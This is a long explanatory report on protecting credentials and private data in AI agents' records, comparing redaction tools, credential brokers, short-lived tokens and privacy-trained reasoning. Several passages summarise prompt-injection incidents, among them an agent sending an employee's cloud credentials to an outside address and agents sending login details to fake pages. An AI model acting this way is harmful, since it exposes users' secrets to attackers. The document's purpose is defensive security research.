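Claude Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 had the best weighted score because it did better with the most dangerous data. That ranking depends heavily on the weights, since two of the 11 data types, credit card and social security numbers, account for 18 of the 37 points. A law firm that mainly wants to hide its clients' names would be better served by the filter with the higher recall. The simple rules were crude (any "@" counted as an email address), so more careful rules would probably do better.

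No filter was best for every model. Claude Opus scored 0.998 on Llama's output but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 leaked just one credit card number in 100 step-by-step trials. If the filters worked on those same trials, a single catch or miss could change the score by almost a quarter of a point. This is a more likely reason for the low score than the researchers' suspicion that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning disguises the data, because they counted only exact repetitions as leaks, and the simple rules did slightly better than every other filter on this model.

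The filters in this study decided whether a response as a whole contained a leak, and the researchers told the judges to replace a leaking response with a short notice. This protects the user's privacy, but an overseer loses the whole reasoning trace even if the only leak is one phone number. The researchers also had to rewrite one judge's prompt because that judge produced long responses that risked repeating the private data.

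### Five misses and a thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes when secrets are rare. If 100 of a company's million log lines contain a secret, a filter that catches 95% of the secrets and wrongly masks 0.1% of the harmless lines would mask 95 lines that contain secrets and about 1,000 that don't.

- Caught: 95% of 100 = 95 lines.
- Missed: 5 lines.
- Masked by mistake: 0.1% of 999,900 ≈ 1,000 lines.

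Only about 9% of the masked lines contain a secret, and five secrets remain in the log.

An attacker may need only one of those five, as at Cursor, because a working password gives the same access whether or not the company removed 95 others. An attacker with a copy of the log can also search it for as long as they like and try scanners that the company didn't use.

A secret that appears many times is harder to remove completely. If it appears nine times and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each copy, the filter catches all nine only 63% of the time. In practice the misses probably aren't independent, since most copies of a key look alike. The copies most likely to survive are those that look different, such as one inside a link or a quoted command. A good filter therefore adds every secret it finds to a list and searches the whole record again for exact matches.

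The thousand false masks mostly harm the overseer. A reviewer who finds a label in place of a commit hash can't check which version the agent changed, or even tell whether the label hides a secret. Masked IP addresses would have hampered Anthropic's search of its archive in the same way. OpenAI similarly warns that if its own filter redacts too much, it can remove context that people need for review and auditing.

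Scanners for known formats can have false-alarm rates much lower than 0.1%. The three scanners Mishra tested each raised between 10 and 68 false alarms on 292,527 lines of real code, a rate of at most about 0.02% of lines. Most of the alarms from Gitleaks and TruffleHog were in Mishra's own project, which contains fake keys for testing. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular projects.

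However, scanners that raise few false alarms often miss many secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on live web applications containing 194 known credentials. Among the existing tools, 78.4% of what Titus flagged was correct, but it found only 20.6% of the credentials, while SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms. The study's own scanner had the best balance between avoiding false alarms and finding credentials.

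Agents' sessions may contain far more secrets than an ordinary log. In Khan and K S's sessions, about 1.3% of entries contained a suspected credential. At that rate, the filter in the example would leave about 650 secrets unmasked in a million entries, while the number of false masks would hardly change. A company with such records should probably accept more false masks to miss fewer secrets.

### Screenshots

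Redacting screenshots like those in PixelLeak requires a tool that can read images. *ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) tested how well tools redact both text taken from screens and the screenshots themselves. Beaumont has a commercial interest in the subject, because the page is signed on behalf of Mediar Inc. and the best screenshot detector in the test is Beaumont's own. Beaumont says the company doesn't use the results to sell a redaction product.

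The text test used 422 short strings such as window titles. A tool succeeded on a string only if it found all the private data in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded on about 91% of the strings, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 88%. Privacy Filter succeeded on 39%, Google's redaction product on 38%, Microsoft's on 35%, and a set of regular expressions on 34%. Window titles contain few clues for a classifier, and some of the private items, such as the names of internal projects, fall outside Privacy Filter's eight categories.

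With images, by contrast, the tools rarely marked all the private data. Beaumont generated images that resembled Slack, Outlook and other programs, and 190 of them contained private data. The tools had to draw a box around each private item, and a box counted if it overlapped the right area closely enough. Gemini boxed every private item correctly in 4.2% of the images, GPT-5.5 in 3.2% and Claude in 2.1%. Beaumont reports that they usually read the text correctly but put the boxes in the wrong place.

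Beaumont's small detector found everything in 95.3% of the images, but it had trained on other images from the same generator, with the same layouts and pools of names. Beaumont says the figure is "not a claim about real Slack/Outlook screenshots". The result suggests a small specialised model can learn this task, but a company would have to test one on its own screens. The general models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may be better at placing boxes.

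Beaumont also had the three general models work as agents on 25 tasks with private data on the screen, then asked for a brief summary. GPT-5.5 kept all the private data out of its summary in 64% of tasks, Claude in 36% and Gemini in 20%. These rates are rough because there were so few tasks, but the same models had found nearly all such data when asked only to find it. A company that wants to keep private data out of its reports should redact them in a separate step instead of relying on the agent that writes them.

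### Placeholders that match

If a redactor replaces every secret with `[REDACTED]`, an overseer can't tell whether an agent used one password in two places or two different passwords. A *consistent placeholder* solves this by giving the same secret the same label each time. If `[PASSWORD_7f3a]` appears in the settings file, the test login and the pull request, the overseer can tell that the agent published the database password but can't see the password itself.

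One way to make such labels is with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can practically reverse the calculation. But an attacker can recover a guessable value by hashing each possibility and looking for a match. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so a laptop can find a passenger's date of birth from its hash in less than a second. The same attack works on social security numbers, of which there are at most a billion, and on common passwords, which are easy to find in lists. An ordinary hash mainly protects values like long random keys, which have too many possibilities to try.

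A *keyed hash* mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker without the key can't test guesses. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, use a standard one called HMAC for items such as email addresses and file paths:

label = HMAC(session key, type of data + value)

The program creates a random key when the session starts. When it finds a private item, it combines the item's type (such as "email address") with its value, computes a keyed hash of the two, and replaces the item with the resulting label. A table on the developer's machine links each label to the original value.

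The choice of key determines what an overseer can find out later. Xia and Park use a new key for each session, so the same secret gets a different label in each one. If a company used one key for its whole archive, an investigator who found a password on a criminal forum could calculate its label and search for the sessions where it appeared, even though the archive stored only the label. But anyone who could read the archive could also see, for example, that the same unnamed customer appeared in forty sessions, and anyone who stole the key could again guess secrets and check them against the labels.

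### Where to redact

A redactor can run before a tool's output reaches the model, when the host writes the session record, or when a copy of that record leaves the team.

| Point | Who is kept from seeing the secret | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The model, its provider and readers of all later records | The agent may need what the redactor removed |
| Storage | Readers of the stored record | The provider has already received the secret, and later investigators can't recover what is missing |
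| Sharing | The recipient | The full original is still there to steal |

Redaction at capture gives the widest protection, but it can easily stop the agent from working. Xia and Park gave four models 200 short tasks involving files and settings. With the original text, the models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks. With generic redaction, each model completed 2.5%. Labels that named the type of data raised completion rates to only 20.5% to 38.5%, because the models could no longer produce valid file paths and commands.

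SlotGuard, Xia and Park's own system, brought the success rate back to between 89.5% and 100%. It keeps the shape of file paths and replaces each credential with a fake one of the same format. When the model uses the fake in a command, a program on the developer's machine swaps in the real one. The tests used artificial tasks, and some real tasks depend on a credential's exact characters. If the fake password for the ferry company's database had not contained a `#`, the agent might never have found the fault. An overseer might also mistake a realistic fake for a real leak.

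Redacting records when they are stored doesn't interfere with the agent's work. Khan and K S take this approach to an extreme by storing only approved fields, such as which kind of tool the agent used, when, and whether it succeeded. Their record contained no credential-like strings because it held no messages, commands or tool output. The record was still useful for oversight. They used it to estimate that agents finished 23.4% of code-changing episodes without checking the result. But they had to go back to the original commands to find errors in their method, including one case where it had counted copying a script to another machine as running it. A monitor that looks for bad intentions in an agent's reasoning couldn't use such a record, because it contains no reasoning.

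Redacting records only when they are shared suits a company that doesn't know yet what it will need from them. Because the company keeps the originals, it can remove more for an outside contractor than for a colleague, and it can run a better tool on the originals next year. If a tool removes something that isn't secret, someone can recover it from the original. The company does have to decide who may read the originals.

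Exact masking makes few mistakes, so it is fairly safe to use early, on credentials that the agent doesn't need to read. A classifier or a language model is better for copies of records that are about to be shared, where a false alarm is easy to correct.

### What still gets through

A scanner that doesn't decode text misses encoded secrets. According to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*, the Betterleaks scanner decodes text by default, even if it has been encoded two or three times. This helps with standard encodings, but not with a password that an agent spells out in words or writes backwards.

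Redaction can also miss a secret that has been split into parts. This happens innocently when, for example, a program prints a long key over two lines. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in invented sessions and split 200 of them into parts. All 200 could be reconstructed whether secrets were replaced with ordinary labels or with fake values, and they account for each method's entire 23.5% leak rate. SlotGuard caught all 200 by tracking related pieces across the session, but it relies on keywords and patterns, and Xia and Park did not test it against someone actively trying to recover the secrets.

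Some session records also contain blocks that a redactor can't read, such as the hidden reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues studied. A scanner flags nothing in such a block because the block looks like a long run of random characters. The only safe option is to delete the whole block before sharing the record.

Redacting by list or pattern cannot remove a fact that a reader can work out from what remains. In one of Xia and Park's examples, SlotGuard turns the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows that the document is in the legal folder. If the agent next opens the severance policy and then the calendar of a three-person team, a colleague reading the record could probably guess that Bob is being laid off. To prevent that, SlotGuard would also have to hide the policy and the calendar, but then an overseer could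 no longer follow what the agent had done.

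## Can an agent use a credential without seeing it?

A company can often keep credentials out of the text an agent handles, instead of redacting them later, because the agent needs the access a password gives and rarely the password itself. A *credential broker* is a service that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. The agent asks for an action, the broker logs in and carries it out, and only the result enters the model's context window. In the two published tests described below, no key reached the agent through the broker, but both tests were small, and in each case the broker's own makers did the testing. A broker also doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it is entitled to, and it can't withhold private data that the agent has to read.

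### What happens to a request

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker that runs as a separate program on the agent's machine. A request passes through it roughly like this:

1. The agent's host opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so another program can't simply claim to be the agent.
2. The agent names an action and a credential label, such as "send a request to api.example.com with OPENAI_API_KEY". The label is only a name.
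3. The broker checks the request against the company's rules. It can refuse, approve, or require further approval. If it approves, it returns a *handle*, a temporary reference to this one permission that doesn't work in any other session.
4. The agent sends the handle with the content of its request. The broker checks that the handle is still valid, that nobody is replaying an old message, and that the address and format match what it approved.
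5. The broker adds the real key and makes the call.
6. It removes credentials from the response, passes on the rest, and writes an entry in its log.

The broker has to control the address because models are bad at judging where it is safe to send a password. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models login details for invented services. When a user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, the models sent account details to fake login pages in 20% to 77% of runs. Nearly all did worst when the address was right but the connection was unencrypted. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked details in 91% of those cases, compared with 9% when the address was misspelled. A broker rule that fixes the exact address and requires encryption would block both kinds of leak without relying on the model's judgement.

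### The ferry company with a broker

Suppose the ferry company's settings file holds the label `BOOKINGS_DB` instead of the password. Whenever the website starts, a program that the agent can't read replaces the label with the real password. The agent sees that the website's login was rejected and asks the broker to try the same credential. The broker logs in with `tide#Lantern7` and reports success, so the stored password must be right and the website must be misreading it. The agent can't see the # sign, so it tests the settings reader with made-up passwords containing different punctuation, and `abc#123` comes back as `abc`.

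| Record | What it contains instead of the password |
|---|---|
| Tool output and context window | The label and "login succeeded" |
| Reasoning trace | An argument that the stored password works, so the fault is in the reader |
| Provider's log and local session record | Copies of the same text |
| Progress note | A warning that the reader cuts passwords off at a # |
| Commit and pull request | `abc#123` |

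The repair takes a few more steps, but a reviewer can follow every one. An attacker who read the progress note could guess that the real password contains a #, which isn't much help. All this depends on removing the password from every place the agent can read. If an old copy of the settings file is still in the project folder, the agent may well open it.

### How well has the boundary held?

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by the company where all five of them work. They describe a leak in five stages. First, someone puts a key in a prompt, a file or a tool's settings. Second, the system copies it into histories, logs and generated code. Third, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake causes the key to be disclosed or misused. Fourth, the key lets someone read, change or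 delete things. Fifth, it keeps working outside the original session. The vault is meant to prevent the first two stages, but Kenney and colleagues say that keeping the key in a vault doesn't deal with the last two.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 in the vault's *sandbox*, the isolated environment where an agent's code runs. One gave the code access to GitHub, the other to FRED, an economic data service. The code searched for keys in the places an attacker would try, including environment variables (settings that the system passes to a running program) and 12 common file locations. It also contacted *echo services*, which send back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault attached a key to requests for the wrong destination. They set the expected result of each check beforehand.

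All 16 checks scored for security came out as expected, and none found a credential. GitHub accepted a request that the code sent without a key, so the vault must have added one. The echo services returned no key, and OpenAI's service rejected a request because it had no key.

The FRED login failed because the vault was set up to send the key in a request header, but FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues treat this as a safe failure and a warning that a vault doesn't check its own settings. The failure also means the FRED experiment doesn't confirm that the vault ever attached a key, so the GitHub results deserve more weight.

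The study has no leak count for agents without the vault. Instead, the researchers used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. For a connection with too many permissions, it fell only from 20 to 15. The researchers didn't repeat the checks, test redirects, or try an approved service that an attacker had taken over. They also didn't test a model under attack, which they call the most valuable next step.

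Jin and colleagues compared three systems by trying to extract API keys from them. Two gave the agent the key, and the third used their broker. The first two leaked the key in every trial, and the broker never did. The trials ran from scripts with fixed prompts, which probably explains the 100% leak rate, so that rate is weak evidence of how often agents leak keys in practice. No system leaked SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to remote machines, so that test couldn't show any benefit from the broker. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request on a local machine, and every legitimate task still succeeded.

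Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security test in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. A boundary that kept the file out of Claude's reach would have prevented Claude from sending the credentials.

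### Four failures and a passkey for agents

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, starts from five incidents and judges how each would have gone under a proposed new design.

| Incident | What happened | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tool injection, 2025 | A malicious post in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones; one token covered them all | Contained |
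| Comment and Control, 2026 | A crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents, which leaked the repositories' secrets | Blocked |
| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–26 | Attackers stole tokens through crafted branch names and used settings files to get around trust prompts | Contained |
| Nx "s1ngularity", 2025 | Malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using installed AI tools to help search | Blocked |
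| Shai-Hulud, 2025–26 | A self-spreading program stole tokens and published itself in its victims' own packages | Blocked |

Ganesan identifies four kinds of failure in these cases. The agent and any program it started could read the credentials. Safeguards ran inside the agent, so text that subverted the agent could switch them off. Credentials allowed more than the task required, and for longer. And services couldn't distinguish an agent's actions from its owner's, or tell who had authorised them.

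In Ganesan's view, vaults and proxies solve only part of the first problem, because the secret behind them still works for anyone who steals it. That seems a little unfair to CapSeal, which also runs its checks outside the agent and limits each permission. But someone can still copy an ordinary API key kept behind a broker.

The proposed design borrows from *passkeys*, which let people log in without a password. The person's device holds a private key, usually in a security chip, and uses it to sign a one-time challenge from the website. The website can check the signature but never receives the key. The browser supplies the site's address, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because each login requires a gesture from a person.

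In Ganesan's version, a separate program on the agent's machine uses the security chip to hold a different private key for each service. The host, not the model, supplies the address from the live connection. A person signs a *mandate* with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, when the permission expires, and which actions need fresh approval. To publish a package, for instance, the agent would need someone to approve that exact action, perhaps on a phone. Each signature also goes into a chained record that links the action to the person who allowed it.

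Nobody has built the full system, so the outcomes in the table are Ganesan's predictions. The chip stops an attacker from copying a key, but most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malicious software on the same machine might still get one. People may also approve requests without reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of its permission prompts.

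### How far practice lags

Ganesan cites *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools. The survey found that 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or access tokens, which often stay valid for a long time. Only 8.5% used *OAuth*, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% took them from environment variables.

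These figures are approximate. A language model classified the servers from their README files (the descriptions that come with the code), and it couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of them. Without those, OAuth's share of the servers that needed credentials would be about 14%. The data are more than a year old, and Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells credential management. OAuth use also doesn't measure broker use, since an agent can hold an OAuth token itself and a broker can hold a fixed key. Still, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, also concludes that agent software handles secrets in improvised ways, without standard practice.

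Developers are only partly to blame. MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many tools ask for API keys because some of the services behind them don't support OAuth.

### Credentials that expire

A company can also limit the damage from a credential that leaks. A *short-lived token* stops working after minutes or hours, and a *narrowly scoped* one permits only certain actions. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft technical standard, gives the example of a token that can only post to one Slack channel and lasts 60 seconds.

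Hartman compares three ways to give an agent access. The broker can make every call itself, as CapSeal does. It can use the real credential to get a short-lived token and give that to the agent. Or, for old services, it can give the agent the real credential and cancel it afterwards. Hartman recommends the short-lived token wherever a service supports it. The agent then calls the service directly, so the broker doesn't slow down every request or stop all work when it fails. But the agent still holds a working credential for a while, and an attacker who steals it before it expires can use it. A service can prevent this by requiring the agent to sign each request with a second key, which makes the token useless on its own.

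Short lifetimes are especially useful for credentials that end up in stored records. Almost any one-hour token in the session records stolen from Cursor would have expired long before the attacker arrived. A company that uses such tokens can keep complete session records for overseers with much less risk from the credentials in them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends temporary credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

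Limiting a token's permissions is a less reliable safeguard. Anthropic considered this for Managed Agents, its hosted service, but noted that it depends on assumptions about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic decided to keep tokens out of the sandbox entirely. A setup program uses the token to copy the code repository and connect it, so the agent can save and fetch changes without handling the token. For other tools, a proxy takes the credentials from a vault and makes the call.

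### The broker's log

A broker can make oversight better as well as safer, because it sees every use of a credential and can record it without the credential. For the ferry company's test login, an entry might read:

`10:42 | agent session 318, for J. Moreau | test login, bookings database | BOOKINGS_DB | allowed by rule 12 | succeeded`

An overseer can learn from the broker's log who used which credential, where and when. The session record contains much of the same information, but scattered among commands and partly in the agent's own words. The agent can't leave anything out of the broker's log or misreport it there. Jin and colleagues also chain the entries cryptographically so that later changes are detectable, and Hartman wants the broker to issue no credentials while the log is unavailable.

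The log can also help expose a theft. If the database's own records show a login at 03:00 that is missing from the broker's log, someone is using the password elsewhere.

The log is much less informative about why an agent acted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies, describes an invented purchasing agent with broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Every log entry looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. An investigator would need the reasoning trace and the tool outputs to find when the agent began following the attacker's instructions.

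Hartman's design records the agent's stated reason for each request, but the broker must ignore it when deciding whether to approve, because a compromised agent could write a persuasive one. The reason is recorded so that investigators can compare it with what happened later. A broker therefore works best alongside a full session record, and it makes that record safer to keep because fewer passwords appear in it.

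### Where a broker doesn't help

The purchasing agent is an example of a *confused deputy*, a trusted program tricked into acting for someone who lacks permission. A broker doesn't prevent this. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare that puts agents behind a credential proxy. An attacker who takes over one of these agents can't get the keys but can still send requests through the proxy, which limits the damage by restricting destinations, request rates and message sizes.

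Even a correct list of allowed destinations can be too permissive. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a malicious file contained instructions for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to upload the user's files to Anthropic's own service using the attacker's API key. The network filter allowed the request because the agent needed access to that service to function, and the files went to the attacker's account. Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only the session's own token.

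GitHub adds a check on what the agent produces. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes automated workflows in which the agent has no access to secrets and can only propose changes. After the agent finishes, other programs check the proposals, remove any secrets from them and enforce limits, such as three pull requests per run.

Responses can also contain secrets. A broker that masks only the secrets it holds will miss someone else's key shown on a settings page, or one printed by a script like those Chen and colleagues studied.

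A broker also puts many credentials in one place. Hartman points to LiteLLM, which companies use to route requests to many AI providers and which holds a key for each. In March 2026, attackers added code to it that stole credentials from the machines where it ran, in a campaign that affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman proposes splitting a broker into one part that approves requests but never touches credentials, and another that holds the credentials but can't approve anything. An attacker who broke into the second part could still capture credentials while it was using them.

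Whoever sets up a broker has to configure each service correctly, as the FRED failure shows, and block the ways around the broker. Blocking them is hardest with coding agents, which need compilers, scripts and much of the machine they run on. GitHub gives its agents a read-only view of the whole machine and hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them. A small team whose developers keep keys all over their laptops would have to find and move those keys first.

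Private data is the hardest kind of secret to keep from an agent because, unlike a password, it may have to be read to be used. An agent can't answer a passenger's complaint, for example, without reading it. Sometimes a broker can withhold the private details. An agent checking that the booking site works again needs to know that the database returned 12 bookings, but the broker can leave out who made them. An agent rescheduling a patient's appointments, however, may have to know that the patient is having chemotherapy in order to leave enough time between them. Once that fact is in the context window, it may also appear in the reasoning trace, depending on how the model writes.

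## Can models be trained to leave secrets out of their reasoning?

An agent may have to read that a patient is having chemotherapy, but it may not need to repeat that in its reasoning. In experiments on small open-weight models, training considerably reduced leaks in the reasoning trace. In the best case, Qwen 3 14B's leak rate on one test fell from 88% to 10%. The same training lowered the model's score on maths problems from 45% to 28%, and most of the trained models leaked more in their answers. Researchers have also tried long instructions and direct changes to a model's internal activity, with less consistent results.

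Redaction can clean a trace only after the model has written it, and by then the provider may have stored it or the host may have passed it to another agent. If the model never writes the secret, neither the trace nor any notes based on it need cleaning. The tool output still contains the secret, however, so training the model to leave secrets out protects only the text it produces.

### A leaking trace and a private one

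Suppose an agent has to book a patient's next treatment. A leaking trace might read:

> Ines Duarte had chemotherapy for lymphoma on 3 March. Her sessions must be at least 21 days apart, so the earliest date is 24 March. The clinic is closed that day, so I'll offer 25 March.

A private version of the same reasoning could be:

> The record gives the patient's last session and the minimum gap between sessions. The earliest date is 24 March. The clinic is closed that day, so I'll offer 25 March.

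An overseer can follow the plan in both versions, and anyone with permission to open the record can check the date. The second version is slightly harder for the model, which has to add 21 days to 3 March without writing down either. This sum is easy for a current model, but a longer calculation might not be.

### Training without any private data

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026; first posted as *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*) treats leaks as a failure to follow instructions. Models often ignore instructions about their reasoning traces, and "don't repeat the password" is one such instruction. A model that learns to follow instructions about its reasoning should therefore also follow one about privacy, even if its training never mentioned privacy. Leaving privacy out of the training also prevents the model from learning to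 avoid only the kinds of secret that privacy examples would contain.

The researchers took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to simple maths problems and had another model rewrite each trace to follow a randomly chosen instruction. There were three kinds:

- Format, such as writing the reasoning as bullet points or as a dialogue.
- Style, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein or Jack Sparrow.
- Type of reasoning, such as deduction or step-by-step elimination.

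They then *fine-tuned* six models, meaning they trained the finished models further on small sets of examples. The smallest set had 1,000 examples with instructions about the trace only. Sets of 2,000 and 3,000 examples added instructions about the answer.

The researchers left each model's own weights unchanged and trained *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that a program can attach or remove. They trained 18 adapters for each model with different data and settings, then chose the best ones using a separate set of maths problems.

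The adapters that were best at getting models to follow instructions about their reasoning made them worse at following instructions about their answers. On IFEval, a test whose instructions differ from those in the training data, Qwen 3 8B originally followed 39% of instructions about its reasoning and 87% of those about its answer. With the best reasoning adapter, it followed 76% of the reasoning instructions and 47% of the answer instructions.

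*Staged Decoding* avoids this by using two adapters for one reply. The model writes its trace with the reasoning adapter attached. When the model produces the end-of-reasoning marker, the program pauses, swaps in an adapter chosen for answers, and lets the model continue from the same text. With this method, Qwen 3 8B followed 76% of instructions about its reasoning and 86% of those about its answer. In a timing test on the 4B model, the swap added about 13 milliseconds to a 13-second run.

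### How much the leaks fell

Puerto and colleagues measured privacy on two tests. PasswordEval, by Sam and colleagues, tests models on password-protected information. PEEP consists of 2,062 conversations between people and chatbots, with private details such as names and places labeled. In both tests, the prompt included an instruction to keep the secrets out of the reasoning and one worked example. A program searched for exact copies of the secrets.

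The table compares the untrained models with the same models under Staged Decoding. The PasswordEval column combines leaks of the password and of the information it protects. The maths problems come from a different test, MathIF, which contains no secrets.

| Model | Leak rate in traces, PasswordEval | Leak rate in traces, PEEP | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 74% → 78% | 81% → 58% | 28% → 15% |
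| Qwen 3 4B | 86% → 55% | 86% → 39% | 41% → 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87% → 21% | 80% → 46% | 41% → 23% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 88% → 10% | 82% → 14% | 45% → 28% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 88% → 46% | 83% → 27% | 35% → 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 25% → 8% | over 99% → 28% | 41% → 26% |

These improvements are large even though the training data contained no secrets, which supports the idea that the models leaked partly because they didn't follow instructions while reasoning. Only the smallest model got worse, and only on PasswordEval.

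In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, the models leaked more in their answers under Staged Decoding than before training. The increase was under one percentage point for Qwen 3 14B on PasswordEval, but leakage rose from 3% to 18% for Phi 4 14B on PEEP. Overall privacy scores still improved in eleven combinations because the reasoning traces leaked so much less, but this is a poor tradeoff where users see only the answer.

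After training, Qwen 3 8B also produced an empty reasoning trace in an average of 1,188 of the 2,062 PEEP conversations, which the untrained model never did. Puerto and colleagues left these replies out of the privacy scores, so the 46% in the table covers fewer than half of the conversations. Empty traces can't leak names, but they also leave overseers without any written reasoning to check.

Cleaner reasoning traces helped only moderately against attackers. When an injected instruction told the models to repeat their reasoning in the answer, the share of answers containing private details fell from 68% to 58% for Qwen 3 14B but rose from 22% to 35% for Phi 4 14B. The conversation still contained the details, so a model under attack could have copied them from there.

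The prompts also made the task easier than an agent's usual work, because they identified the secret. In one PasswordEval example, the instructions forbade the model to write the keyword "HeritageRevive" in its reasoning. The untrained Qwen 3 14B wrote, "The keyword is 'HeritageRevive', but I can't mention it." The trained version wrote only that the user hadn't given the password. An agent that opens a settings file has to recognise which strings are secret without being told.

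### Training on private examples

*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) takes the more direct approach of training models on examples of reasoning that leaves out sensitive details. Its training set has 350 questions about medical and financial records, each paired with a correct answer and a reasoning trace of this kind. In one example, a user asks for a patient's home address and insurance number. The trace identifies both requested items as protected and cites the policy against sharing them, but contains neither the address nor the number.

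The researchers fine-tuned five open models on this set, also with LoRA adapters, and gave them a short privacy instruction. For comparison, they gave the original models a much longer prompt. It listed the kinds of personal data to protect and included instructions to replace each item with a label such as `[PERSON]` and reason only with the labels.

GPT-5.1 generated the test questions, which covered six situations. In some, the private data was irrelevant to the question. In others, the model needed the data, or it looked relevant but wasn't. Some questions tried to manipulate the model, for instance by claiming authority or urgency, and these produced the most leaks with every method.

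Das and colleagues measured leaks in two ways. One was the share of the trace that consisted of private data:

leak rate = tokens of private data in the trace / all tokens in the trace

The other was a privacy score from 0 to 100, which GPT-4o mini gave after reading the trace. Each cell below gives three results in order, for the original model, with the long prompt, and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Private data as a share of the trace | Privacy score |
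|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% / 5.8% / 0.1% | 93 / 99 / 97 |
| Phi-4 | 12.1% / 2.5% / 1.3% | 85 / 99 / 90 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.2% / 4.1% / – | 78 / 97 / 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% / 1.3% / 0.8% | 67 / 80 / 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 6.8% / 7.6% / 1.5% | 60 / 80 / 83 |

The dash stands for an error in the paper, where the reported reduction for QwQ is larger than the rate it started from.

The main finding of *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* is that models that are good at following instructions can avoid leaks with prompting alone, while weaker ones need retraining, according to its abstract in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The privacy scores fit this finding. Prompting did better for the first three models, which Das and colleagues consider the stronger ones, and fine-tuning did better for the other two, though by only about two points for DeepSeek.

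The counts don't fit it, because fine-tuning gave the lowest share of private data for all four models with usable figures, and GPT-OSS had a slightly higher share with the long prompt than with no intervention. The two measures can disagree because the share depends on the length of the trace. Three tokens of private data make up 5% of a 60-token trace but only 0.1% of a 3,000-token one, so a prompt that shortened the trace could raise the share without adding any leaks. Neither measure is quite right for a password, since one copy anywhere in the trace is enough to expose it.

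Other studies also give reason to doubt that prompting is enough for strong models. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, telling models not to repeat personal data made no significant difference. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, models were supposed not to restate personal data, but Claude Opus did so in 85% of step-by-step responses and OpenAI's o3 in 64%, though the prompts also asked for the data. The long prompt by Das and colleagues is more detailed than the prompts in either study, which may be why it worked better. Prompts are easy to change, so prompting is a sensible first step, but a company would have to measure the result on its own model.

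Task performance hardly fell. Utility scores, also assigned by GPT-4o mini, started between 97 and 99 out of 100 and never dropped by more than about three points. But the questions were probably too easy to reveal a loss of reasoning ability, since the scores were so close to the maximum.

### Steering the model's internal activity

The third method needs no training. As a model reads, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. Researchers have found that some traits of a model's behaviour correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, so adding suitable numbers to a hidden state can push the model towards or away from a trait. In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that corresponds to leaking.

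They used the test with invented user profiles from *Leaky Thoughts*, and set aside 15% of the prompts to find the direction. They ran the model on these prompts, sorted them by whether the resulting trace leaked, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The *steering vector* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = average state before leaking traces − average state before clean traces

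steered state = original state + λ × v / |v|

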